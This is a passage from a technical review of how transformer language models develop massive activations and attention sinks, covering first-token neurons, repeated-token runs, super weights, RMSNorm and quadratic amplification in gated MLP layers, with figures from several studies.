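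Sun and colleagues tested how reliably the first position has this effect. For each of seven models, they placed every token in the vocabulary at the first position and counted how many became spike tokens, meaning tokens with massive activations.

| Model | Vocabulary | Spike tokens when first | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 31,887 | 113 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 31,889 | 111 |
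| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 127,956 | 300 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 152,064 | 149,587 | 2,477 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 152,064 | 149,645 | 2,419 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 151,936 | 151,830 | 106 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 151,936 | 151,824 | 112 |

Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of tokens became spike tokens when they were first in the sequence, but they rarely did at later positions. The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Sun and colleagues found that the embeddings of these characters are still close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them.

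Attention treats these exceptional characters like any other first token, and their vectors also go through M, but the result doesn't activate the neurons. M probably relies on something that trained embeddings share and random ones lack. The neurons therefore depend slightly on which token comes first, although almost any token in that position activates them.

### Why the second token is different

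The second token can attend to the first, so its attention output is usually a mixture. *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, by Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), estimates how mixing affects the length of that output. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and share a common direction, with cosine α between each vector and that direction, but are otherwise random. If the attention weights are p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected squared length of their weighted average is

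α² + (1 − α²)(p₁² + p₂² + …)

For the first token, the sum of squared attention weights is 1, so the output has length 1. When α = 0.5 and attention is spread evenly over four tokens, the sum is 0.25 and the output's length falls to about 0.66, because the random parts of the vectors partly cancel.

Peng and colleagues measured the same decline in the first attention layer of Llama models without a begin token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average length was 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second and 0.66 at the ninth. They conclude that the MLP layers recognize the first token by this difference in length. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Llama 3.2 1B, the averages for the first two tokens differ by only 1 percent (1.04 against 1.03), so a neuron that relied on length alone would often fire on the second token too.

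*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, by Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), describes a more specific mechanism in Llama 2 7B. In the heads of the model's first attention layer, a token's query and its own key are nearly at right angles, so the token's attention score with itself is close to zero. Other tokens score higher, so the head attends to them when there are any.

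Suppose a token's attention score is 0 with itself and 5 with any other token. At the first position, its weight on itself is 100 percent, because it can attend only to itself. At the second position, the weight drops to 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7 percent. This head separates the first token from the second almost completely, whereas a head with even attention would give the second token a weight of 50 percent on itself.

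The first token already stands out in untrained models, because the variance of the hidden vectors is lower at later positions. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) suggests that training then builds on this difference, which is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

### The neurons involved

Yona and colleagues compared token vectors after Llama 2's first attention layer and found that a flat boundary separates first tokens from all others. The gate vector of neuron 912 in the first MLP layer separates the two groups perfectly. No single dot product could do this if attention had not already separated them. Perfect separation doesn't show that the model relies on this neuron, and the study's ablations concern other neurons, in the layer where the large values appear.

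To find these neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of the vector each one adds to the residual stream at the begin token. They set the activations of the top candidates to zero and kept the neurons whose removal sharply reduced the length of the residual stream. Their main test input for Llama 2 contained six tokens, including "one", "the" and "dust", each repeated 1,200 times. Removing the neurons shortened the residual stream both at the begin token and at the repeats. Results were similar in three other models, with only one or two neurons responsible in each.

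| Model | MLP layer | Neurons | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Third | 7003 | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | Second | 7890, 10411 | 1,000 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Second | 198, 2427 | 4,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Second | 7310, 8572 | 1,200 |

The last column shows roughly how often a token must recur before the later copies have the same effect as a first token.

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found neuron 7890, but by searching Llama 2 for neurons with unusually long gate and up vectors. It was one of the clearest cases. They then measured both of its inputs at each position. At the first token, the MLP input points in nearly the same direction as the gate vector, and the up product is very large. At later tokens, the gate alignment is low or the up product is negligible, so the neuron barely activates.

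The timing is similar in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Peng and colleagues removed the begin token and found that the first position already forms a separate cluster before the second MLP layer. After that layer, the vector at the first position points in almost the same direction whatever the first token is.

### Runs of identical tokens

Unlike ordinary text, a sequence that repeats one token many times can show whether a first-token neuron responds to absolute position or to what attention has added. The neuron should fire only on the first copy if it responds to position, and on every copy if it responds to what attention has added.

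When a text consists of a single repeated token, a model without position vectors has the same residual stream at every copy, even with rotary encoding. In each head, all copies have the same value vector v, and because the attention weights sum to 1, the weighted average of these vectors is also v. The fiftieth copy therefore gets the same attention output from attending to 50 tokens as it would from attending only to itself.

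Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* and tested it on four models. They counted the share of heads in which the first token receives more than 30 percent of attention on average:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
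| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The neurons still fire despite the zeros. They fire on every copy, so all copies have massive activations and the first one no longer attracts more attention than the others.

In normal use, Llama models start with a begin token, and then the copies are no longer exactly alike. Let k tokens precede the run, with values v₁ to v_k. The head's output at a later copy differs from v by

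a(i,1)(v₁ − v) + … + a(i,k)(v_k − v)

The difference comes only from the attention that still goes to the earlier tokens. Yona and colleagues prove that after n copies, its length is at most 2rk·e^δ/n, where r is the length of the longest value vector and δ depends on how far apart the attention scores can be. The difference shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, but a large δ can make this slow.

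The scores from the earlier example show how slowly the weight on the begin token falls as copies accumulate. If a copy scores 5 with the begin token and 0 with each of the n copies, its weight on the begin token is e⁵/(e⁵ + n). That is 94 percent after 10 copies, 60 percent after 100 and still 13 percent after 1,000. The score of 5 is arbitrary, but the result fits the hundreds or thousands of repeats that the models needed. It also explains why a word repeated three times in a row in ordinary text doesn't activate the neurons.

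Yona and colleagues found that the norm of the residual stream at a repeated token grows as the token is repeated more times, until it approaches the norm at the beginning-of-sequence token. So the activation of these neurons varies gradually, depending on how much of the attention output still comes from other tokens.

Some tokens never produced the effect in Llama 2, including "Another", "bit" and "dust". Yona and colleagues leave the reason open. These common tokens are probably not among the 113 that fail to produce the effect even in the first position, since those are mostly rare characters. More likely, 1,200 copies were too few to outweigh the tokens before them.

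To test whether the effect depends on neuron 7890, they edited the model while it ran. They took the neuron's up product at the second token, where it is normally small, and used it at all later tokens. Llama 2 could then repeat a word many times without losing track, and its scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than one point. The model evidently doesn't need this neuron to fire after the first token, at least for text like that in the benchmarks.

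The tokens don't have to be identical. In Llama 2's first layer, the output of a single head is often enough to mark a token as first, and the head varies with the token. One head marks word fragments such as "Sch" and "Com", and another marks words such as "elements" and "description". When the whole input was "Sch Com", the residual stream after the second MLP layer had a length of 18.4 at the first token and 16.5 at the second, which is far above normal for a second token. The head had no token from another group to attend to, so its output at "Com" still resembled that of a first token.

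### Models that keep the first token distinct

The argument about identical values does not apply to GPT-2 XL, because its learned position vectors make the copies of a repeated token already differ at the input. The first token keeps most of its extra attention, as the table above shows.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the first position vector causes attention heads to concentrate on the first token. They gave the model repeated tokens and swapped the first token's position vector with that of another token. After a swap with the fifth token, the share of heads concentrating on the first token fell from 62.3 to 1.4 percent, while 57.6 percent concentrated on the fifth. After swaps with later tokens, about half of all heads concentrated on the token that had received the first position vector.

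The causal mask still applied in these experiments, so the first token attended only to itself. It nevertheless lost nearly all of its special status without its usual position vector. GPT-2 XL therefore identifies the first token mainly by its position vector. Gu and colleagues measured attention, so they did not identify the neurons that respond to this vector.

*Attention Needs to Focus*, by Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), compares the effect of repeated tokens across a wider range of model designs. Attention stops concentrating on the first token in Llama 2 and in Bloom, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. It still concentrates there in GPT-OSS, an openly available OpenAI model, even though GPT-OSS has no position vectors. GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the denominator of each head's softmax, so the weights on the actual tokens sum to less than 1.

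The argument about identical values fails when the softmax denominator has an extra term. If all scores are 0 and the extra term is 1, the head's output is v/2 at the first copy, 2v/3 at the second and 10v/11 at the tenth, where v is the value vector shared by all copies. The output grows with position, so an MLP neuron can distinguish the copies. Fu and colleagues also attribute the result to the extra term.

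### Full stops and line breaks

Delimiter tokens such as full stops and line breaks can also become spike tokens, even in the middle of a text. Sun and colleagues attribute this to how delimiters attend in the early layers. Delimiter embeddings point in nearly the same direction as g, the learned vector in RMSNorm, so RMSNorm multiplies their largest coordinates by the largest entries of g. The resulting vectors are longer than those of other tokens.

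A longer vector raises a token's score with itself more than its scores with other tokens. The score ℓ(i,i) is the product of i's own query and i's own key, and both grow with the length of xᵢ. In a score with another token, only the query does. Suppose a token scores 2 with itself and 3 with one earlier token. It then gives itself 27 percent of its attention. If its vector doubles in length, the scores become 8 and 6, and its weight on itself rises to 88 percent. (If the score with itself were negative, a longer vector would lower it further.)

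Once a delimiter attends almost only to itself in enough heads, its attention output is close to Mxᵢ, as it is for a first token, so the same neurons can fire whatever comes before the delimiter. The evidence for this explanation comes from tracing how delimiters behave inside trained models. It would be stronger if preventing delimiters from attending to themselves made the massive activations disappear.

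### Position or self-attention

The most direct test, by Li and colleagues, changed what a token can attend to but not its position. In Llama 2 7B, they blocked the eleventh token from attending to any earlier token and let the tokens after it attend as usual. The eleventh token immediately became a new attention sink, although it was neither a delimiter nor a repeat. A token therefore doesn't have to be first, at least to have this effect on attention.

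Li and colleagues also produced a sink without changing the mask. They took the attention output o of one token and moved it further from the average μ:

o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

The larger they made λ, the more attention the token received. Multiplying o itself by λ did not have this effect. Since λo = λμ + λ(o − μ), both changes scale the token's deviation from the average by λ, but multiplying o also scales the average, μ. So the response seems to depend on how far a token's attention output stands out from the average, not on its overall size. Li and colleagues describe this as a difference in variance, but variance is a property of many texts, while a neuron receives a single vector at each token and can respond only to where that vector lies.

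The opposite test would give the first token something besides itself to attend to. An ordinary causal mask prevents this, but Transformer-XL, an older design, approximates the test. It processes text in blocks and lets each block attend to stored vectors from the previous one, so during training the first token of a block can usually attend to more than itself. Fu and colleagues found that attention in Transformer-XL concentrates on punctuation and other special tokens instead of the first token.

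Some models may recognize the begin token itself. When Peng and colleagues removed this token from the input to Mistral 7B v0.3, the share of heads that concentrate on the first token fell from 87 to 2 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell only from 94 to 89 percent, and it hardly changed from the third layer onward. They attribute the drop in Mistral to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens can no longer attend to the first one. The results for an earlier Mistral version do not fit this explanation well, because long runs of ordinary tokens activate the same neurons as the begin token in that version. The difference between the versions remains unexplained.

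Common training practice makes the begin token an unreliable marker of the first position. As Gu and colleagues describe, developers usually join documents together and cut the result into pieces of equal length, so a piece can start in the middle of a document, with any token. Peng and colleagues trained two models with about a billion parameters each, one with begin tokens and one without. Heads came to concentrate on the first token in both models, but sooner in the one with begin tokens. After 20 billion tokens of training, 36 percent of heads concentrated on the first token in the model with begin tokens and 10 percent in the other. After 100 billion, the figures were 77 and 80 percent.

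In Llama-type models, first-token neurons respond to an attention output that comes almost entirely from the token itself, or from tokens so similar that the result is the same, rather than to position. The first token always has such an output, but a delimiter, a late copy in a long run of repeated tokens, or a token whose mask blocks attention to earlier tokens can have one anywhere in the text. In GPT-2 XL, the evidence suggests that these neurons respond to the first position vector, and therefore to position itself.

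## How a neuron writes a massive activation

When the first-token neurons of a Llama-type model fire, they add a few very large values to the token's residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) named these values massive activations. Its working definition is a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the stream at that layer.

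For a short sentence, the residual stream of Llama 2 7B holds about 40,000 values at each layer, and at most four of them are massive. In one case the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. The fifth was 157, still about 800 times the median, so the definition does not sharply separate massive values from the rest. The largest values reach about 7,100 in Mixtral 8x7B and more than 15,000 in Llama 2 70B.

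In a given model, the channels are the same in every text. Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens through several models. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations occurred only in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B, they occurred in channels 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token. Mixtral also had them at some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

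Massive activations differ from the outlier channels that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied, which are moderately large at many tokens. Mingjie Sun and colleagues looked for channels with magnitudes above 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and 6 percent of tokens. They found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which carried massive activations.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

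Massive activations vary little from one text to the next. Over the 100 sequences, the two largest values in Llama 2 7B had means of 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. In Llama 2 13B, the spread was about 1 percent of the mean.

To test whether the model depends on these values, Mingjie Sun and colleagues changed them once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. In one version they set the massive activations to zero, and in the other to their means over the 100 sequences. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five benchmarks.

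| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B perplexity | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 13B perplexity | Llama 2 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Replacing massive activations with constants does not hurt the model's performance, so performance does not depend on the small differences in their values between texts. Mingjie Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like fixed biases.

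The zero test is harder to interpret. A control set the same number of median-sized values to zero, and performance did not drop. But removing a value of 0.2 barely changes a token's vector, while removing values of 2,557 and −1,507 takes away almost all of its magnitude. Removing them also inflates the other values. When they are present among the vector's 4,096 channels, RMSNorm divides the whole vector by about 46. Without them, if the remaining values are around 0.5, it divides by about 0.5, so the remaining values enter the next layer about 90 times larger. The collapse shows that later layers fail on this altered vector, but not how much of the damage comes from the missing values and how much from the inflated ones.

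*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the zero test with randomly chosen values as the control. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest values lowered accuracy from 63 to 26 percent, while zeroing four random values left it almost unchanged at 64 percent. In Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest values lowered accuracy from 41 to 21 percent. Random values are nearly always small, so this control has the same weakness.

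They also found massive activations in networks that are not transformers, including a simple network that has a residual stream and classifies handwritten digits. That network has no attention and processes no text, so massive activations can occur without either.

### From the step-up layer to the last layers

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Shangwen Sun and colleagues) traces massive activations through the layers of several models. One or two early layers write them, the residual stream carries them almost unchanged through the middle layers, and one or more late layers cancel them.

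| Model | Layers | Layer that writes them | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP of layer 2 | MLP of layer 31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP of layer 7 | MLPs of layers 35 and 36 |

Before the step-up layer, the vectors of tokens that will later spike are about as large as any others. Mingjie Sun and colleagues also saw the massive values in Llama 2 7B appear abruptly after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. The layers in between contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to the affected channels, so the values persist because nothing removes them. When Fahradyan and colleagues trained networks without residual connections, massive activations still appeared in early layers but mostly did not reach later ones.

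The canceling layers add values of about the same size as the massive activations but with the opposite sign. These layers read the residual stream only after normalization, which removes most of the information about its size, so they have little way to measure how much to subtract. Subtracting a roughly fixed amount works because massive activations are nearly the same in every text.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found a similar jump at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. The jump stayed at layer 7 for commonsense questions, mathematics and open-ended text, and for inputs from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens long. They also report new massive activations at the first token in the last two layers, but do not explain them. These may be the canceling outputs, since the last two layers do the canceling in Qwen3 8B.

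### The neurons and weights responsible

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) followed the begin token through the early layers of Llama 3 8B to see where in a layer the extreme values arise. They were already present in the output of the second MLP layer, before it was added to the residual stream. A few neurons within that MLP layer had extreme activations.

Oh and colleagues ranked the neurons in this layer by the size of their activation at the begin token. In each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the top two neurons were the same pair that Yona and colleagues found by removing neurons, so the identification does not depend on one method.

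They then tested how much the models rely on these neurons. In one test, they set the gate and up vectors of the top five to zero, so those neurons output zero at every token. In the other, they kept those five and zeroed the rest of the neurons in the layer. Each table cell gives average perplexity on three text collections and average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | Unchanged | Top five silenced | Only top five kept |
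|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.2 / 73.0% | 122.7 / 39.4% | 21.0 / 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4 / 80.1% | 7,707 / 38.9% | 6.9 / 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 / 81.3% | 1,135 / 38.1% | 5.8 / 76.4% |

In Llama 3 8B, the gate and up vectors of the five neurons make up about 0.0005 percent of the model's weights. Oh and colleagues infer that pretraining concentrates on these "massive weights". A simpler reading is that the other 31 layers can mostly make up for the loss of this layer's ordinary neurons, but no other layer writes the massive activations.

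Gemma 2 is an exception, since silencing every neuron in the corresponding layer made no noticeable difference to its accuracy. The model normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much a single neuron can add.

A model's performance can depend heavily on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set to zero the weight through which neuron 7003 of the original Llama 7B writes to channel 3968. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70 to 35 percent, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Setting 7,000 other weights to zero, including some larger ones, lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. In Llama 2 7B, the corresponding weight connects neuron 7890 to channel 2533, one of the two channels in which Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations.

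Setting this weight to zero shrank the massive activation in Llama 7B by 75 percent, so other neurons must write the remaining 25 percent. Yu and colleagues then restored the massive activation by hand, with the weight still at zero, and recovered only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. The weight acts at every token where neuron 7003 is active, so removing it may also affect tokens without massive activations.

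A weight's size alone does not make it critical. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that removing the largest weights did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B, although they were larger (1.20) than the critical ones in OLMo-1B (0.83). A large output weight has little effect if the neuron's activation stays small.

### A quadratic amplifier

A gated neuron multiplies two dot products, so its activation can grow with the square of its input. Shangwen Sun and colleagues use this to explain how a vector of ordinary size can give rise to values in the thousands. For neuron i, let aᵢ be the gate vector, bᵢ the up vector and vᵢ[k] the entry of the output vector for channel k. The MLP layer adds to channel k

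y[k] = the sum over i of vᵢ[k] × Swish(aᵢ·x) × (bᵢ·x)

The derivation has four steps:

1. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that Swish changes the gate products of spike tokens in Llama 2 7B only slightly, so they replace Swish(aᵢ·x) with aᵢ·x.
2. The product (aᵢ·x)(bᵢ·x) equals xᵀ(aᵢbᵢᵀ)x. Adding up the neurons gives y[k] ≈ xᵀUx, where U is the sum of the matrices vᵢ[k]aᵢbᵢᵀ.
3. Transposing U does not change xᵀUx, so U can give way to the symmetric matrix S = (U + Uᵀ)/2. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular unit eigenvectors s₁, s₂ and so on, directions that it only stretches, by factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Therefore xᵀSx = λ₁(s₁·x)² + λ₂(s₂·x)² + …
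4. In the channels with massive activations, one factor is far larger than all the others. Keeping only that term gives y[k] ≈ λ(s·x)².

After normalization, x has length √d, if one folds RMSNorm's learned vector into the gate and up vectors. Since s has length 1, s·x = √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Squaring gives

y[k] ≈ λ × d × cos²θ

(The last line of the paper's derivation leaves out the square.) Llama 2 7B has d = 4,096, so an input that points exactly along s produces 4,096λ, and one at 60 degrees to it produces 1,024λ. For a vector in a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/4,096, so the output averages λ. Two inputs of the same length can therefore produce very different outputs, depending only on their direction.

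In the simplest case, a single neuron's gate and up vectors are both multiples of s. If a = αs and b = βs, the neuron's activation is αβ(s·x)², and λ for channel k is αβv[k]. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the gate and up vectors of the neurons involved are nearly parallel.

Massive activations appear in few channels because few channels have a large λ. They appear together because those channels share nearly the same direction s, and the ratio between them stays fixed because it depends only on the channels' λ values.

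The magnitudes from Llama 2 7B at the start of this section fit the last point. The ratio of 2,622 to 1,547 is 1.69, and the ratio of 802 to 477 is 1.68. If these pairs come from the first token and a delimiter, the activations at the two tokens differ about threefold in size but have almost the same ratio between channels. The relative spread over 100 texts is also 5.5 percent in both channels, as expected if a single varying number multiplies two constants.

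First tokens align with s because each of them attends only to itself.

A product of two dot products makes large values easy to reach, but a model can reach them without one. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of MLP layer. The largest value was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with plain GeLU neurons. It was 688 with purely linear MLP layers and 637 when attention layers replaced all the MLP layers. In the last two designs the values built up gradually over many layers, while SwiGLU and GeLU could produce them in a single step.

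### One input channel in Llama 3.2 1B

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that one channel of the step-up layer's input is enough to determine whether massive activations appear, even though the direction s could involve thousands of channels. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, which has 2,048 channels and 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer. Its step-up layer is the second layer.

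They gave the model sequences of five random tokens with no begin token. In one example the first token was "stejně", a piece of Czech. Its normalized input to the second MLP layer had a value of 8.807 in channel 894 and magnitudes below 2 everywhere else. At the other four tokens, channel 894 held 0.814, −0.763, 0.335 and 1.029. Only the first token came out of the layer with massive activations. (Channel 894 is where the layer receives its signal. The massive activations themselves appear in other channels.)

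#### Random vectors

A correlation at the first token could still depend on something else about that token, so Mao and colleagues fed the MLP layer random vectors instead of vectors from text. They drew each value, with a random sign, from a distribution that occasionally gives very large numbers, then swapped the largest value into a chosen channel. The layer produced massive activations when they chose channel 894, but not when they chose channel 0 or channel 1742.

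They repeated the test using distributions with larger or smaller extreme values. The largest output ranged from about 40 to about 400 and increased with the value in channel 894. The sampled vectors did not correspond to any token or position, so the layer responds to a number in its input, wherever that number comes from.

#### Why one neuron dominates

The weights show how channel 894 has this effect. Let x now stand for the value in channel 894 alone. A neuron has a gate weight A and an up weight B for that channel, and the other channels add some amounts p and q to its two dot products. Its activation is

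Swish(Ax + p) × (Bx + q)

Suppose x grows while everything else stays fixed. If A is positive, Swish(Ax + p) approaches Ax + p, and the activation grows like ABx². If A is negative, the gate closes and the neuron contributes nothing. Mao and colleagues prove that the output of the whole layer then approaches

x² × (the sum of ABv over all neurons with positive A)

where v is each neuron's output vector. The same holds for any input channel, so the quadratic growth alone does not make channel 894 special.

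Channel 894 stands out because the neurons contribute to it so unevenly. Mao and colleagues gave each neuron a coefficient, which is AB|v| if A is positive and zero otherwise, where |v| is the length of the neuron's output vector. For channel 894, neuron 1417 accounts for 99.98 percent of the sum of the squared coefficients, the highest concentration among all 2,048 channels.

The layer's limiting output is therefore almost exactly a multiple of neuron 1417's output vector, with an angle of about a third of a degree between them. Most of that vector's weight is in a few channels, the same ones where massive activations appear.

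The quadratic amplifies moderate differences in the input. Channel 894 is 8.807/1.029 = 8.56 times as large at the first token as at the highest of the other four tokens, and 8.56² is about 73. Massive activations in this model reach about 400, so the same formula would give the other token only about 5.5. This calculation assumes large inputs, and 1.029 is not large. At that value the remaining channels can matter as much as channel 894, and Swish reduces the gate product noticeably, so the true ratio could be quite different.

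#### Whether channel 894 is necessary

The random vectors show that a large value in channel 894 is sufficient, but another experiment by Mao and colleagues casts doubt on whether it is necessary. In ten ordinary sentences, they replaced the first token's value in channel 894 and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. The token received 89 percent of the attention on average with its usual value of 8.81, and about the same with every replacement down to −2.5. Its share dropped to about 46 percent only at −7.5 and below.

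Replacing 8.81 with an ordinary value such as 0 or 1 therefore didn't remove the attention sink, although other tokens with such values have no massive activations. The first token may keep a smaller activation that still attracts attention, or its other channels may also drive neuron 1417. If the drop marks the point where the neuron's gate closes, then Ax + p reaches zero somewhere between x = −7.5 and x = −2.5. The other channels would then supply between about 22 and 46 percent of the usual gate product, and channel 894 would be the largest single contributor.

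Mao and colleagues identified the corresponding channel in each model as the one whose average input differs most between the first and second tokens. This method always returns one channel, even when several contribute. They acknowledge that explaining some models may require more channels, and they do not explain why training settles on a particular one.

### Two accounts of the same layer

In the first step of their derivation, Shangwen Sun and colleagues treat Swish as if it left the gate products unchanged. Mao and colleagues reject this step. They compared the gate products of all neurons in the step-up layer at the first token with the values after Swish. If Swish changed nothing, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths between the two vectors would both be 1.

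| Model | Layer | Input channel and sign | Main neurons | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310, positive | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 2 | 717, positive | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894, positive | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2, negative | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ 32B | 5 | 4626, negative | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
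| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1395, negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

(Layers are numbered from 1, while channels and neurons keep the paper's numbering, which starts at 0.) Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption approximately holds only for Llama 2 7B. The number of models that satisfy it depends on the threshold, since the DeepSeek model, a version of Llama, comes close. The assumption clearly fails for the two Qwen-based models in the last rows.

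But the test covers the whole layer, and a massive activation depends on only a few neurons. Suppose one neuron has a gate product of 20 and 800 others have −1. Swish leaves the 20 unchanged and shrinks each −1 to −0.27. The cosine similarity is then 0.83 and the length ratio 0.62, close to the figures for Llama 3.2 1B, even though the neuron responsible for the massive activation is unaffected. A low score therefore rules out the approximation for the layer as a whole, but doesn't show that the main neurons deviate from the quadratic formula. Mao and colleagues' result is also quadratic.

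The two accounts make different predictions about sign. The expression λ(s·x)² has the same value for x and −x, so an input pointing opposite to s should also produce massive activations. With the actual Swish function, the gate of a neuron that responds to s closes for such an input, so the neuron adds almost nothing. In Llama 3.2 1B, Mao and colleagues found that setting channel 894 to 25 at the first token produced massive activations, but setting it to −25 did not. The quadratic formula therefore holds for only one sign of s·x, and Mao and colleagues' version, in which each model has a fixed sign, is more accurate.

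The two neurons the table lists for Llama 2 7B are the same two that Oh and colleagues and Yona and colleagues had found. The two listed for the DeepSeek model are the same as those in Llama 3 8B, so the mechanism evidently remained in place when the Llama model was trained further to make the DeepSeek version.

### What RMSNorm adds

RMSNorm scales every token's vector to the same length, then multiplies it elementwise by a learned vector g, so the step-up layer's inputs can differ in length only because of g. Shi and colleagues measured the lengths after this multiplication in Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, the first token's input was about as long as the others. At layer 7 it was much longer, because more of the first token's vector lay in channels where g has large entries.

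For example, suppose a model has four channels, g = (5, 1, 1, 1), and tokens A and B have normalized vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0). Both vectors have length 2, as RMSNorm requires, but multiplying by g increases A's length to 10 and leaves B's at 2. If a neuron's gate and up vectors each weight the first two channels equally, both dot products are five times as large for A as for B. If the gate products are also large enough for Swish to leave them almost unchanged, the neuron's activation is about 25 times as large for A.

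Shi and colleagues describe RMSNorm and the MLP layer as two joint causes of massive activations. Mathematically, the division between them is partly arbitrary, because multiplying the input by g has the same effect as multiplying every gate and up vector by g. Shangwen Sun and colleagues multiply the gate and up vectors by g, so their λ and s already include the effect of any large entries of g. The value of 8.807 in channel 894 also includes the effect of g, so it could be high because the first token's stream is large in that channel, because g is large there, or for both reasons.

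Shi and colleagues also removed each component of layer 7 in turn. Without RMSNorm, the massive activation remained but was much smaller. This shows that normalization affects its size, although removing it also gave the MLP layer inputs on a different scale from those it was trained on. Without the MLP layer, large values still appeared at the first token in the middle of the model but faded in deeper layers. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that the MLP layer both generates and sustains massive activations. But an MLP layer acts only once, and the residual stream carries its output forward. More likely, the remaining layers wrote smaller values, which later layers canceled.

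## How extreme activations attract attention, and what they are for

Tokens with massive activations usually become attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. In *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives much attention but carries little information, so a token that many heads attend to because of its content is not a sink.

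Researchers first became interested in attention sinks because of a practical problem. To save memory on long texts, some systems delete a model's stored keys and values for old tokens. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, recount how Xiao and colleagues found that perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once those of the first few tokens were deleted. Keeping four of these tokens fixed the problem, even though they carried almost no information.

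The usual measure, which Gu and colleagues used, is the share of heads with a sink. Shangwen Sun and colleagues call it the sink ratio. They use inputs of 64 tokens and count a head if any token in the first half receives more than 0.3 of its attention on average. The ratio depends heavily on this threshold. At 0.3, nearly all heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold of 0.8 and found sinks in 46 percent of heads in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

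### From massive activation to sink

The normalization before each attention layer changes a spike token's vector drastically. Take the two pairs of large values from Llama 2 7B again, and suppose that each pair belongs to one spike token, in the same two channels. Let all other channels hold values around 0.5. RMSNorm divides the first vector by about 48 and the second by about 15:

| Channel | Token A, before | Token A, after | Token B, before | Token B, after |
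|---|---|---|---|---|
| First spike channel | 2,622 | 55.1 | 802 | 55.0 |
| Second spike channel | 1,547 | 32.5 | 477 | 32.7 |
| Typical other channel | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

After RMSNorm, the values are no longer extreme, since it cannot produce a value above √4,096 = 64 in this model. The threefold difference in size between the tokens has disappeared, and so has nearly everything that distinguished their content. Shangwen Sun and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B, where spike tokens have varied vectors before the step-up layer but a cosine similarity close to 1 afterward.

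When a head computes a spike token's key, only the matrix columns for the spike channels matter, and their weights are always about the same, so the key is nearly identical in every text. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens in a given head usually vary in only one or two dimensions.

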